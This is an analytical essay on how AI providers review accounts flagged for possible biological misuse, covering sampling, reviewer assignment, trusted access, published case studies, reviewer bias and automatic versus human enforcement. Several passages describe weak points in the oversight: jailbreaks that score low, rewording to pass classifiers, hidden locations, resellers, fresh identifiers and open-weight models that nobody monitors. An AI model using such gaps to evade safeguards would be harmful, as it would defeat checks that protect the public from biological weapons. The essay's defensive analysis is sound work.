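All these methods direct reviewers to accounts that the detectors already score highly. Reviewers also have to read some low-scoring accounts to find out what the detectors miss, which leaves less time for flagged cases. If the seven reviewers spent 10% of their time on random samples, they could clear only 210 cases from the main queue, barely more than the 208 that arrive. The provider would need an eighth reviewer to do this safely.

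That 10% would cover about 1,200 sampled accounts a year. In the constructed example, the second stage drops about 9,800 flagged accounts a week, of which 0.9 on average are harmful. A year's sample would have about a one-in-ten chance of including a harmful account. If reviewers found none, the dropped accounts could still include up to about 25 harmful ones a week. Random sampling can therefore show that the second stage is failing badly, but it can't distinguish a stage that misses one harmful account a week from one that misses ten.

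A provider learns more from the same review hours by sampling most heavily just below the threshold, where missed cases are more likely, and then correcting for the uneven sampling when it estimates the total number of missed cases. Some of the sample should still come from the lowest scores, because the detector may give a very low score to an attacker with an effective jailbreak. The missed accounts that matter most may therefore not be near the threshold.

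Sampling also gives the provider less biased data for retraining. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) describes a related difficulty in fraud detection, the selective labels problem, in which a company may learn that a purchase was fraudulent only if it let the purchase go through. An AI provider has nearly the reverse problem, because it mostly learns about misuse in the accounts that somebody read. If it retrains its detector only on those accounts, the new version will tend to miss the same kinds of misuse as the old one.

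Reviewing a random sample intrudes on people's privacy, since nearly everyone in it is innocent and no detector has flagged their conversations. Providers can reduce the intrusion by removing names and limiting who sees the sample, but a reviewer who can't see the whole account will find the conversations harder to judge.

### Matching cases to reviewers

One reviewer may know virology well, and another may be better at spotting a false identity. Machine learning researchers study how to use such differences under the name "learning to defer". An older approach sends a case to a person whenever the software is unsure. Learning to defer also estimates how likely a person is to be right about that case, and gives it to the software or the person, whichever is more likely to decide correctly.

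When several people share the work and their hours are limited, choosing the best decision-maker for each case separately doesn't work. If one fraud analyst is better than the rest at everything, most methods would send that analyst every case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* points out that the analyst should ideally take only the hardest cases, where colleagues are most likely to err.

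In an invented example, two reviewers, Ana and Ben, have one hard case and one easy case to review, and each has time for only one. Ana is right on 95% of hard cases and 99% of easy ones, and Ben is right on 60% and 97%. The expected number of correct decisions is 1.59 if Ana takes the easy case, where she is most accurate, and 1.92 if she takes the hard case and Ben takes the easy one.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built a method for doing this across a whole team. A classifier estimates the probability that a case is fraud. Another model, trained on past decisions, estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a given case correctly. It needs only one analyst's decision per past case, whereas earlier methods for teams assumed that every analyst had judged every case. A solver then looks for the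 assignment of the whole batch that maximises

Σ P(decision-maker j is right about case i) × A(i, j)

where A(i, j) is 1 if case i goes to j and 0 otherwise. Every case goes to exactly one decision-maker, and each analyst receives a fixed number of cases. The researchers also gave expensive mistakes more weight when they trained the models.

The researchers tested the method on a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, modelled on real ones. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and the assignment system divided the alerts equally or nearly equally among nine simulated analysts and the classifier. The researchers varied the share of legitimate applications that the alert model flagged (5% or 15%) and the relative weight given to the two kinds of mistake, which made six scenarios. They ran each scenario 25 times with different training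 data and capacities.

Alves and colleagues report that the cost of mistakes fell by 8.4% on average. In the scenario with the 5% alert rate and their standard cost ratio, where a missed fraud costs about 18 times as much as a wrongly rejected customer, the cost per 100 alerts was 3.4 with their method. It was 3.63 with an existing method of learning to defer, 4.0 with random assignment and 4.58 when the classifier decided alone. So about half of the improvement over the classifier came from using the analysts at all, and the rest from assigning cases well.

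The method did better than the alternatives in five of the six scenarios. The result was inconclusive in the sixth, where the alert rate was low and a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a false alarm. Biology probably resembles that scenario most, since missing a weapons project is far worse than briefly restricting a researcher. However, the method was clearly better with the same costs and the higher alert rate.

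Using it on biological flags faces larger obstacles. The researchers simulated the analysts and generated their errors by formula. Training used about 2,900 past decisions per analyst, each with a known right answer. A reviewer who reads 30 cases a week would take almost two years to make that many decisions, and by then the AI models, the detectors and some of the reviewers would have changed. Many of those decisions would also lack a reliable right answer, because the provider seldom learns what a banned user was planning.

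Two smaller lessons transfer more easily. Alves and colleagues trained their classifier on all the alerts, including the ones it would normally pass to a person. A classifier that specialised in easy cases would do badly when analysts were away and it had to take the hard ones. They also warn that the best analysts could look worse than their colleagues because they receive the hardest cases. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases so that managers can compare them fairly, which a review team could do without machine learning.

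### Vetting researchers in advance

A provider can also prevent many false flags by vetting researchers in advance. Under trusted access, it verifies who they are and what they work on, then relaxes the restrictions on their accounts.

In the constructed example, 50,000 biologists receive 80% of the false flags. If the provider vetted half of them and their false flags disappeared, the weekly cases would fall from 208 to about 128, which four reviewers could handle. But vetting 25,000 people for an hour each would take 25,000 hours and save only 60 hours a week, so the provider would need eight years to recover the time. If the same people belonged to 500 institutions and the provider spent 10 hours vetting each institution, it would recover the time in about 19 months. This may be one reason why providers prefer to vet organisations. The researchers would benefit more than the provider,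 because they would see about 4,000 fewer false flags a week from the first stage.

Vetted users still produce some flags. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI continues to block help with weaponisation and to monitor for abuse. Flags from these users deserve more attention than ordinary ones because the system has already allowed for the user's profession.

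Looser safeguards also make these accounts attractive targets for theft and for misuse by insiders. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it pays outside firms to watch for leaked access keys, especially those of organisations with exemptions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply. The terms also cover internal misconduct policies and a named lead who oversees access and watches for insider threats, and customers must notify OpenAI of any suspected misuse within 24 hours. This moves part of the reviewing to someone at the institution, who can ask researchers in person what an experiment is for.

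### Who can get trusted access

OpenAI has several access programmes. The trusted access terms cover its mainline models. For GPT-Rosalind, the specialised biology model it announced in April 2026, eligible institutions submit a form that a staff member reviews, according to OpenAI's *Request access*. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes another programme for vetted developers and government partners who work on defences against biological threats. OpenAI pays the access costs for that programme, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*.

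Anthropic built its Life Sciences Verification Program for Claude Mythos 5.1 with the US government. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards for vetted users. In September 2026, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants, but Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic was then working with the government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. Anthropic says researchers with grants from its rare-disease programme may also be eligible for exemptions from the biology classifiers. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Google DeepMind is looking to give the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab trusted access to its Gemini models.

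Most of these routes go through institutions, and researchers object to this in the OpenAI forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. The original poster fears that scientists in Brazil and similar countries, who already have less equipment and computing power, will now face another barrier. Another user, who wanted only a spelling check on a finished manuscript, tried to register as an individual researcher without success.

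Lower prices address only part of the problem. In August 2026 Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, which should help small laboratories, but it still restricted researchers in biology and chemistry to its less capable Opus-class models.

The immunology student in the forum thread proposed verifying individuals every year instead, using a background check, transcripts or grant numbers, an automatic publication search and a questionnaire. A provider could automate much of this, which would avoid the 25,000 hours in the example. People could also apply themselves if their universities won't. But a publication record shows that someone is competent, and a competent person with bad intentions is more dangerous than a novice. An individual's account also wouldn't be monitored by an employer's security team. A reasonable compromise would be to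 reduce false flags on verified individuals' routine work and reserve the most sensitive capabilities for supervised institutions.

James Diggans, who heads policy and biosecurity at the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience, told TIME that general limits on chatbots are frustrating but right, according to the Bulgarian-language article *Твърде опасен за хората?* on Vesti.bg.

Researchers who can't get access may switch to another model. According to bede.im, Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about using saponin, a soap-like plant compound, to break open human cells in clinical samples before sequencing. Four leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered it. A molecular biologist who knows the technique scored two of their answers at 85% and the older Opus 5's at 75%. This was one question with one judge, but it suggests that a blocked researcher can switch without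 losing much. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider sees the conversation, so nobody can flag or review it.

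## How a reviewer judges a case

A reviewer has to work out what the user was doing and, as far as possible, why. Besides the flagged messages, the reviewer can look at how the conversations developed, what else happened on the account, any institution the user mentions and whether the user tried to hide anything.

The most detailed public examples are five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could endanger them.

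According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, leads come from detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then review the activity, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts.

### Five cases from 2026

| Subject of the research | What raised the case | Context that influenced the assessment | Action, and the rule cited |
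|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus (grant application) | A classifier blocked the request | Work planned at a military institute; a platform that concealed its users' location | Bans; findings shared with other AI companies and governments; no rule cited |
| Avian influenza | Not stated | Credible institution; weeks of use; hidden identity; probable access to virus samples | Ban; no rule cited |
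| Orthopoxviruses, the smallpox family (grant application) | Not stated | State-associated laboratory; an account shared by many customers | Ban; no rule cited |
| Animal venoms | Not stated | Medical aim; state support; concerns about similar research in that location | Ban for evading regional limits |
| Toxins | Not stated | National research programme; deliberately vague progress reports | Ban for breaking the rule on supported regions |

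In the chikungunya case, the classifier blocked every exchange connected with the application, so the model gave no help with it. A first review still found the combination of the research and the military institute worrying enough to investigate further. Investigators then found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. A reviewer who had closed the case because the block worked would have missed the platform. The bans had a limited effect, because the platform's operator was back within days.

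At least three of the other cases probably came from something other than a real-time block. Anthropic's classifiers did not stop the orthopoxvirus application, and they let most of the venom and toxin work through. Anthropic says it designed them to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these scientists were studying new compounds or trying to weaken a virus. A provider that opens cases only when its biology classifier blocks something would probably have missed these cases.

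### What the messages show

The messages show what the user asked for and how much the model helped. They can also show how dangerous the subject is, which determines how urgently the case needs review. They are much weaker evidence of intent. The chikungunya research could have contributed to a vaccine or made the virus more dangerous, and a dishonest applicant could have written the same proposal as an honest one.

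The decision is easy when a user openly states a wish to kill people, but Anthropic considers such openness a sign that the person is not very sophisticated. Even a sincere statement of peaceful purpose may be wrong. The company points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A reviewer could judge a scientist's honesty correctly and still be mistaken about the scientist's programme.

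The amount of help the user received is easier to establish. The avian influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but used only Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked this kind of work. Anthropic read the exchanges in detail and judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical. This lowers the estimated harm, but a reviewer can learn little from it about what the researcher wanted.

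That case also weakens the idea that sustained use on a dangerous subject points to an attacker. A scientist working on an ordinary project also asks for help repeatedly over a long period. A reviewer can therefore use duration alone to rule out passing curiosity, but not to tell a scientist from an attacker.

A reviewer can learn more from how a user's behavior changes over time. They can check whether the questions still fit the purpose the user first gave, and what the user did after a refusal. Someone who explains their work and moves on is less concerning than someone who keeps asking for the same thing under different pretexts. But frustrated researchers also rephrase their questions, particularly when a classifier often blocks harmless ones.

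Reading across conversations matters most when each request looks ordinary. In a case about buying goods for Russian defence customers, Anthropic notes that the price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches each seemed mundane. Their purpose became clear from other evidence on the account, including briefings that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

A change in how a project is described can have two plausible explanations. In the chikungunya project, the original application was to enhance the virus, but later documents emphasised that the modified virus lost functions. The scientists may have reworded the same project to get past a filter, or they may have changed the project. A biologist could compare the planned experiments in the two versions, which would be better evidence than the wording.

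Finally, a case can be too short for a reviewer to step in while the user is still asking for help. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft the whole orthopoxvirus grant application, including its hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. Drafting a grant application is still far from making a weapon.

### What the account and the institution show

An account's history is useful only if the reviewer knows whose history it is. The orthopoxvirus account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A reviewer who treated them as one person would have seen a bewildering range of interests and held one customer's alarming question against the others. The account was also linked to a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned, which was good evidence about the reseller but almost none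 about the scientist.

A named institution can make a request more credible, since a virologist at a public laboratory has an obvious reason to ask about viruses. But users can lie about where they work, and some real institutions raise concerns themselves. Anthropic treated the military institute in the chikungunya case as a reason for suspicion. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks the military link shows little. He told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that the US military also studies infectious diseases, to protect its troops, and that the pathogens in the report already cause disease in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself.

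Anthropic's figures support his caution. The company examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Anthropic did not say how many.

Concealment seems like stronger evidence because honest people usually have less to hide. Koblentz agrees that it can indicate a weapons programme, but he told Gounder that scientists may also hide their location just to get the best tools for their research and careers. An AI and biosecurity expert who spoke to her anonymously also thought the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers getting around a geographical block.

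The block greatly affects how much a hidden location should raise a reviewer's suspicion. In the constructed example, the odds that a case is real after both automated stages are about 1 to 25, or 4%. Suppose 60% of harmful users hide their location and only 6% of harmless ones do. A hidden location then multiplies the odds by 10, raising the chance that the case is real to about 29%. But in a country where the provider doesn't offer its service, harmless users have to hide their location too. The sign is then equally common in both groups, so the chance stays at 4%.

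Reviewers can also count the same fact several times. A state laboratory, a hidden location and an account bought from a reseller may all follow from the scientist living in a country the provider doesn't serve, but a reviewer may treat them as three separate warning signs. If each sign multiplied the odds that the case is real by five, three independent signs would raise the probability from 4% to 83%, while counting them as one sign would raise it only to 17%.

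In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep the agents' identity vague in quarterly progress reports to the national programme. This is more troubling than a hidden location, because scientists normally want a funder to know what they are working on. Still, the researcher may have been following a secrecy rule or protecting unpublished results.

Koblentz told Gounder that he would want to see the researcher's publications and interests, the institution's affiliations, the funding, and any evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. A provider's reviewer can look up the first three when the user's identity is known, but the last is mostly a matter for governments. Koblentz said that without this context, nobody can determine whether or how the research was related to a state weapons programme.

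Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, read the report before publication and drew a stronger conclusion. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, she saw it as real-world evidence for the concern that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building harmful pathogens. Anthropic's published evidence doesn't establish this and fits Koblentz's reading better, because it shows covert use and dangerous subjects but doesn't show that the users were bad actors.

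### A ban for a different reason

Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its regional restrictions, so it did not need to determine the users' intent. These restrictions are a sensible ground for a ban because a reviewer can check an account's location much more reliably than a scientist's plans, and the company can enforce them without accusing anyone of making a weapon.

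However, it is unclear what Anthropic would have done if a university in a country it serves had run the same project. The venom researcher had an explicit medical goal, so the company would have had to decide whether the dual-use content alone justified a restriction. Anthropic concludes more generally that providers should offer such capabilities through trusted access, which avoids the question for vetted users but not for everyone else.

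If staff record a ban for a regional violation as confirmed biological misuse, the count of real cases will be too high. A detector trained on those records may also learn to recognise scientists from certain countries. A reviewer should therefore record separately whether the user broke a rule and what the evidence suggests about harm.

### Missing the rare real case

A reviewer may overlook even good evidence of misuse because real cases are rare. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated this effect in people searching cluttered images.

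The effect can be large. In an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of the images contained a target as when 50% did (Chen and Howe, 2016, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*). *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers missed at least 40% of targets in some experiments where at most 10% of the images contained one. Training doesn't remove the effect, which researchers have also found in radiologists and airport security officers.

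People miss very rare kinds of target even more often. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

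If the eight real cases a week in the constructed example were spread evenly over 20 kinds of project, each kind would make up about 0.2% of the queue. Reviewers would probably get better at recognising whatever comes up most often, such as questions about a common poison, and would be least prepared for an unusual project. If they missed 30% of the real cases, about 2.4 harmful accounts a week would get past them, more than the 1.9 that get past the two automated stages combined.

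That 30% is an assumption, because reading a case differs from these experiments. Participants in a typical test search for a letter T among similar-looking Ls and decide within seconds. A reviewer spends perhaps 45 minutes on text, can go back to earlier messages, and doesn't know exactly what to look for. The reviewer may also read every relevant message and still misunderstand it, an error that letter searches don't test.

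Some of the likely causes apply to case review better than the numbers do. People may stop searching too soon when they expect to find nothing, and a reviewer might likewise close a case after reading a few innocent conversations. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention. A reviewer who has cleared 25 harmless virologists in a row could easily lose attention too. The experiments are therefore good evidence that reviewers will miss cases because misuse is rare, but they are a poor guide to how many.

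Making people work more slowly doesn't solve this. Experimenters have forced a delay before the answer and shown people which parts of the image they hadn't yet looked at, but the effect remained. A minimum reading time for each case is therefore unlikely to be enough.

### When the score influences the reader

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence points against it. A reviewer who first sees a score of 0.95 and a summary headed "possible weapons project" may read an ambiguous message as confirmation. The same message might look like routine laboratory work to someone who hadn't seen the score or the summary.

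The queue's low precision has the opposite effect, making reviewers more likely to dismiss flags. When 96% of cases are false alarms, a reviewer who clears everything is right 96% of the time and soon learns to expect a false alarm. The same team can dismiss ordinary flags too quickly and trust the most alarming ones too much.

Suppose a reviewer recognises 80% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. Of the 208 cases a week, the team confirms about 6.4 real ones and 10 false ones, so only 39% of its confirmations are right. If the score makes reviewers slightly more willing to believe a flag, and they wrongly confirm 15% of the false cases, the share falls to 18%.

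Human review doesn't by itself make a decision reliable. On these assumptions, a provider would ban more innocent people than guilty ones if it banned every user whose case a single reviewer had confirmed.

### Reading before seeing the score

One remedy for automation bias is a blind first reading. The reviewer reads the messages and writes down a provisional judgement before the system shows the score and any AI summary. The reviewer can then change the judgement but has to give a reason. Reviewers can still use the score, and the provider can see how often it changed their minds.

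The main drawback of reading cases blind is that it takes longer, because the reviewer can't begin with a summary. If summaries would cut the average case from 45 minutes to 20, reading all 208 cases blind would take 87 more hours a week, or about three and a half more reviewers. Reading a random tenth blind would take about nine more hours. This would show whether reviewers reach different conclusions when they don't see the score first, though the score could still influence them in the other cases.

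If the queue contains only flagged cases, the reviewer knows that a detector flagged each one and can't judge it completely blind. Mixing in a few randomly sampled accounts that no detector flagged would help.

The argument for blind reading rests more on reasoning than on the search experiments, because people in those experiments had no machine recommendation to follow. A provider could easily test blind reading by giving the same past cases to two groups of reviewers and showing the scores to only one group.

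### A second reader

Evidence that a second reader helps is mixed. Breast Screen Victoria, an Australian screening service, has two radiologists read each mammogram and calls in a third if they disagree. But Chen and Howe cite earlier experiments in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) cite one study that found a benefit from double reading and another that did not. They also warn that double reading may be too expensive.

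The benefit of a second reader depends on whether the two readers make the same mistakes and on what happens when they disagree. The table uses the same assumptions as before, with 8 real and 200 false cases a week.

| Rule for confirming a case | Real cases confirmed | False cases confirmed | Share of confirmations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 6.4 | 10 | 39% |
| Two must agree, with independent mistakes | 5.1 | 0.5 | 91% |
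| Two must agree, and the second repeats half of the first's mistakes | 5.6 | 5 | 53% |
| Either is enough, with independent mistakes | 7.7 | 19.5 | 28% |

Requiring both readers to agree protects innocent users and adds little work, because the second reader sees only the 16 or so cases that the first confirmed. That takes about 12 hours a week, half of one reviewer's time. Letting either reader confirm a case catches more misuse, but someone then has to reread the 192 cases that the first reader cleared, which takes almost six more reviewers.

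One concerned reviewer should be enough to keep a case open or ask a specialist, since a mistake would only waste some time. A provider should require two people to agree before it bans a user or refers them to the police.

The second reader also has to be independent in practice. Someone who receives only confirmed cases knows what the first reader decided and may defer to it, much as people defer to a machine. Mixing in an equal number of cleared cases, unlabeled, would hide the first reader's decisions and uncover some of the cases they wrongly cleared. This would bring the work to about 25 hours a week, or one full reviewer. Two people with the same training may still misunderstand the same experiment, so it helps if one is a biologist and the other knows how people disguise their identity.

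### Test cases in the queue

Providers can also plant cases whose answers they know. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fake image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who spots the image learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to take further training.

Becker and colleagues tested whether such planted targets also help people find real ones. They had 102 students search for a T among Ls in 250 trials, 10% of which contained a real target. Adding 50 test trials with feedback raised the share of real targets the students found, while false alarms stayed below about 2%. Spreading the test trials through the session worked as well as grouping them in one block.

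In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the tests. This is a serious limitation for biological misuse, because a provider can most easily model its test cases on misuse it has already found, and practising on those may do little to prepare reviewers for new kinds. Having red-teamers invent unfamiliar cases would help somewhat.

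Planted cases also seem to work partly by making people more willing to say yes. Chen and Howe compared planted cases with a second reader in a search for targets that appeared in 4% of images, about the same share as in the constructed queue. Either two people read every image, or one person read each image and the time saved was spent on planted targets, which raised the overall share to 44%. In the experiment with the more realistic, tumour-like images, people with planted targets found more real ones but also raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell a target from its background was about the same, and the researchers did not recommend a clinical trial.

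More false alarms would be acceptable at the first reading if a second person checked each confirmation before a ban. The planted cases themselves cost more than they do in a laboratory, because each takes a reviewer as long to read as a real one:

| Share of cases that are real or planted misuse | Planted cases a week | Extra reading, hours a week | Extra reviewers' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (none planted) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
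| 10% | 14 | 11 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 59 | 44 | 1.8 |
| 44% | 149 | 112 | 4.5 |

The 25% row matches the overall share in Becker and colleagues' experiment. Most providers would hesitate to hire two more people to read invented cases, particularly when nobody has shown that the benefit found with letters extends to conversations.

Planting fewer cases is easier to justify as a way of measuring performance. Ten a week would give 520 results a year. If reviewers recognised 80% of them, the provider would know the team's true recognition rate on such cases to within about 3.5 percentage points. The margin for each of the seven reviewers would be about nine points, which is precise enough to spot a struggling reviewer but not to rank the team. Some of the planted cases should be harmless accounts that look alarming, such as those of virologists who have agreed to take part, because otherwise reviewers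 could score perfectly by confirming every flag.

### Asking a specialist

A specialist can answer questions that a general reviewer can't. A virologist can say whether an experiment makes sense for developing a vaccine, and whether a request goes beyond what the stated purpose requires. Someone who studies weapons programmes can say whether an institution's military connection is unusual. One person often doesn't have both kinds of expertise, and neither specialist can know what the user intends.

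If specialists spent 90 minutes on each of the 16 cases that a first reader confirms each week, the work would take 24 hours a week. The provider would also have to show them users' unpublished research, and some of those users might be their direct competitors. Removing names would reduce that problem but would also hide the publication record that Koblentz would want to see.

A reviewer who has missed the danger in a case won't ask for advice about it. Having reviewers compare cases might help. Becker and colleagues describe a study in which people picked the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, although it returned when people in a later study were also asked whether the item they had picked was a target. A provider could have each reviewer pass the most worrying of their 30 or so weekly cases to a specialist,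 even if none seems real. With seven reviewers, this would take the specialist about 10 hours a week. Nobody appears to have tried this on cases like these.

There is little evidence that specialists would judge intent correctly. Koblentz, who is a specialist, thought the published information on the five cases was not enough to tell whether they were connected to a weapons programme. A form that offers only "misuse" and "no misuse" would force such an expert to guess. If the form also offered "cannot tell", the provider could withhold the most dangerous capabilities from the user and ask for more information, without treating the person as an attacker.

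## Who decides, and what a machine may decide alone

A reviewer who can't tell what a user intended still has to close the case. Treating flags only as candidates for human review means that a flag that gets through automated triage opens a case, and a named decision-maker closes it by banning the user, telling the police, choosing a milder measure or doing nothing. It also means that the provider may not take lasting action against a person based on the score alone.

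An action is lasting if it continues until somebody lifts it. A ban is lasting even if the user can appeal, but a restriction that expires after two days is not. A reviewer must read the conversations before approving a ban, because otherwise the decision rests on the score alone. A named person must also be responsible for any decision to take no action, because wrongly clearing a user may be the worse mistake.

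Under these rules, software still drops most flags before anyone reads them. The rules allow this because dropping a flag does nothing to the user. But some dropped flags point to real misuse, so a named person should also approve the threshold for dropping them.

### Why a person should decide

In the constructed example, about 4% of the cases that reach reviewers are real. If the provider banned all 208 accounts automatically, it would ban 200 harmless users a week, or more than 10,000 a year, along with the 8 harmful ones.

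A better classifier would improve those numbers, but a person can check information outside the messages, for instance by calling the user's institute. Software can do some of this and will probably do more as models improve, but it can't be held responsible for the result. When a named reviewer bans someone by mistake, the user can get an explanation from a person who could have decided otherwise. The provider can also retrain the reviewer or give the job to someone else.

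Human mistakes also tend to affect fewer people at once than classifier errors do. A reviewer who misjudges every virologist whose case they see harms at most about 30 users a week, while a faulty classifier update can affect thousands of accounts on the day it goes live.

### What automatic action does better

Nobody can approve each answer while the user waits, so blocking has to be automatic. Acting quickly on an account can matter too, because a user who has found a working jailbreak gets two more days of help if the provider waits two days for a reviewer.

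Software is also more consistent than human reviewers, who may disagree with each other or be stricter on some days than others. It gives identical conversations the same score. Consistency is less valuable when the threshold is wrong, because the software then makes the same mistake with every virologist, but engineers can at least find and correct a consistent mistake.

Human review means that employees read private conversations. In the example, they read the conversations of about 200 harmless users every week, and these may include unpublished research or questions about the user's own health. Some of those users would probably rather lose a feature for a day than have a stranger read months of their messages.

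People are not necessarily more accurate, either. Under the assumptions used earlier, only 39% of a single reviewer's confirmations are correct, and a future classifier with access to the whole account might do better.

Some kinds of abuse lead to too many bans for people to review each one. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts for violations of every kind in the first half of 2026, or about 440,000 a week. Spending even one minute on each account would have taken about 290 people, so most of the bans were probably automatic. Biological cases are few enough that a provider can treat them differently.

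All this is a good reason to let software act first, but a weaker reason to let it make the final decision, because a provider can usually get the benefit of speed from a reversible measure.

### Sorting actions by urgency and reversibility

Suppose p is the probability that a case is real, H is the harm that acting now prevents compared with waiting for a reviewer, and C is the cost to a harmless user. Acting before the review makes sense if

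p × H > (1 − p) × C

When p is 4%, H must exceed 24 times C. If a two-day restriction costs a harmless researcher $200 in lost work, acting at once is worthwhile when it prevents more than $4,800 of expected harm. A one-in-a-million chance of stopping a $10 billion attack is worth $10,000, so a short restriction can easily meet that threshold.

An immediate ban usually fails the same test. Once a restriction has cut off the dangerous help, banning the account two days before a person reviews it prevents almost no further harm, while C becomes much larger.

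| Action | How soon it may be needed | What the provider can undo | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an answer | Seconds | Almost everything, by answering later | Software |
| Temporary restriction | Minutes or hours | Most of it, apart from lost time | Software, until a deadline |
| Account ban | Days, if a restriction is in place | Access, but not missed work | Named decision-maker, with a second reader's agreement |
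| Referral to the police | Hours if a life is in danger, otherwise days | Nothing | Named decision-maker, with a second reader's agreement except in an emergency |

The exception for emergencies should let one person call the police and explain the decision afterwards if no second reader is available, as may happen at three in the morning.

Without an enforced deadline, a temporary restriction lasts as long as the case waits for review. In the earlier example of an understaffed team, a restriction meant for two days would last almost two weeks. But if every restriction expired on time, an attacker could regain access whenever the team was overloaded. A sensible compromise is to restore ordinary use at the deadline and let a named person extend the restriction on sensitive biology, with a written reason.

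### OpenAI's automatic identifier blocks

OpenAI's developer documentation suggests that the company already takes some lasting action automatically. As of late November 2026, the documentation states that OpenAI may restrict or block the safety identifiers that businesses attach to their end users' requests if those identifiers show "risky or suspicious biology or chemical activity".

OpenAI's mildest measure is to hold back an answer while it runs additional checks, after which the user sees either the full answer or nothing. After a "high confidence policy violation", it blocks the identifier, and every later request with that identifier returns an error. The documentation mentions no human review before the block and states that OpenAI "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier".

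OpenAI has a separate procedure for an organisation as a whole. If the organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If such requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access. These rules still refer to GPT-5, although the sample code beside them calls a newer model.

The business therefore gets a warning and about a week to fix the problem, while the individual can be permanently blocked without warning. That seems backwards, because a company has lawyers and a contact at OpenAI, and a doctoral student using the company's software has neither. Someone at OpenAI may read the conversation before it blocks a user, since public documentation often leaves out internal steps. But OpenAI says it couldn't lift the block if a reviewer later found that the student was working on a vaccine.

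In practice, the student may be able to get around the block. The identifier is a code that the business assigns, often a scrambled email address, so the business could issue the student a new one. But OpenAI asks its customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so a customer would have to break that rule to correct OpenAI's mistake. The student could also still use ChatGPT directly. An attacker could do the same, so making the block permanent harms wrongly flagged users but doesn't stop determined attackers.

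OpenAI could keep the speed and drop the permanence by having identifier blocks expire after a few days unless a reviewer confirms them.

### Tumbler Ridge

The best-documented decision about whether to refer a user to the police concerned violence, not biology. In June 2025, a user from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canadian ministers that the company's automated system had detected the account and that reviewers had considered both whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police.

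About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the case, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Management decided against it because OpenAI saw no "credible and imminent planning", but the company banned the account.

On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then a teaching assistant and five students at the local secondary school, before fatally shooting herself. Newsday (2026) reported that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after learning of the attack. After the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

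O'Leary's letter of 26 February describes new referral criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI will consider the risk imminent. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under these criteria if it discovered the account today.

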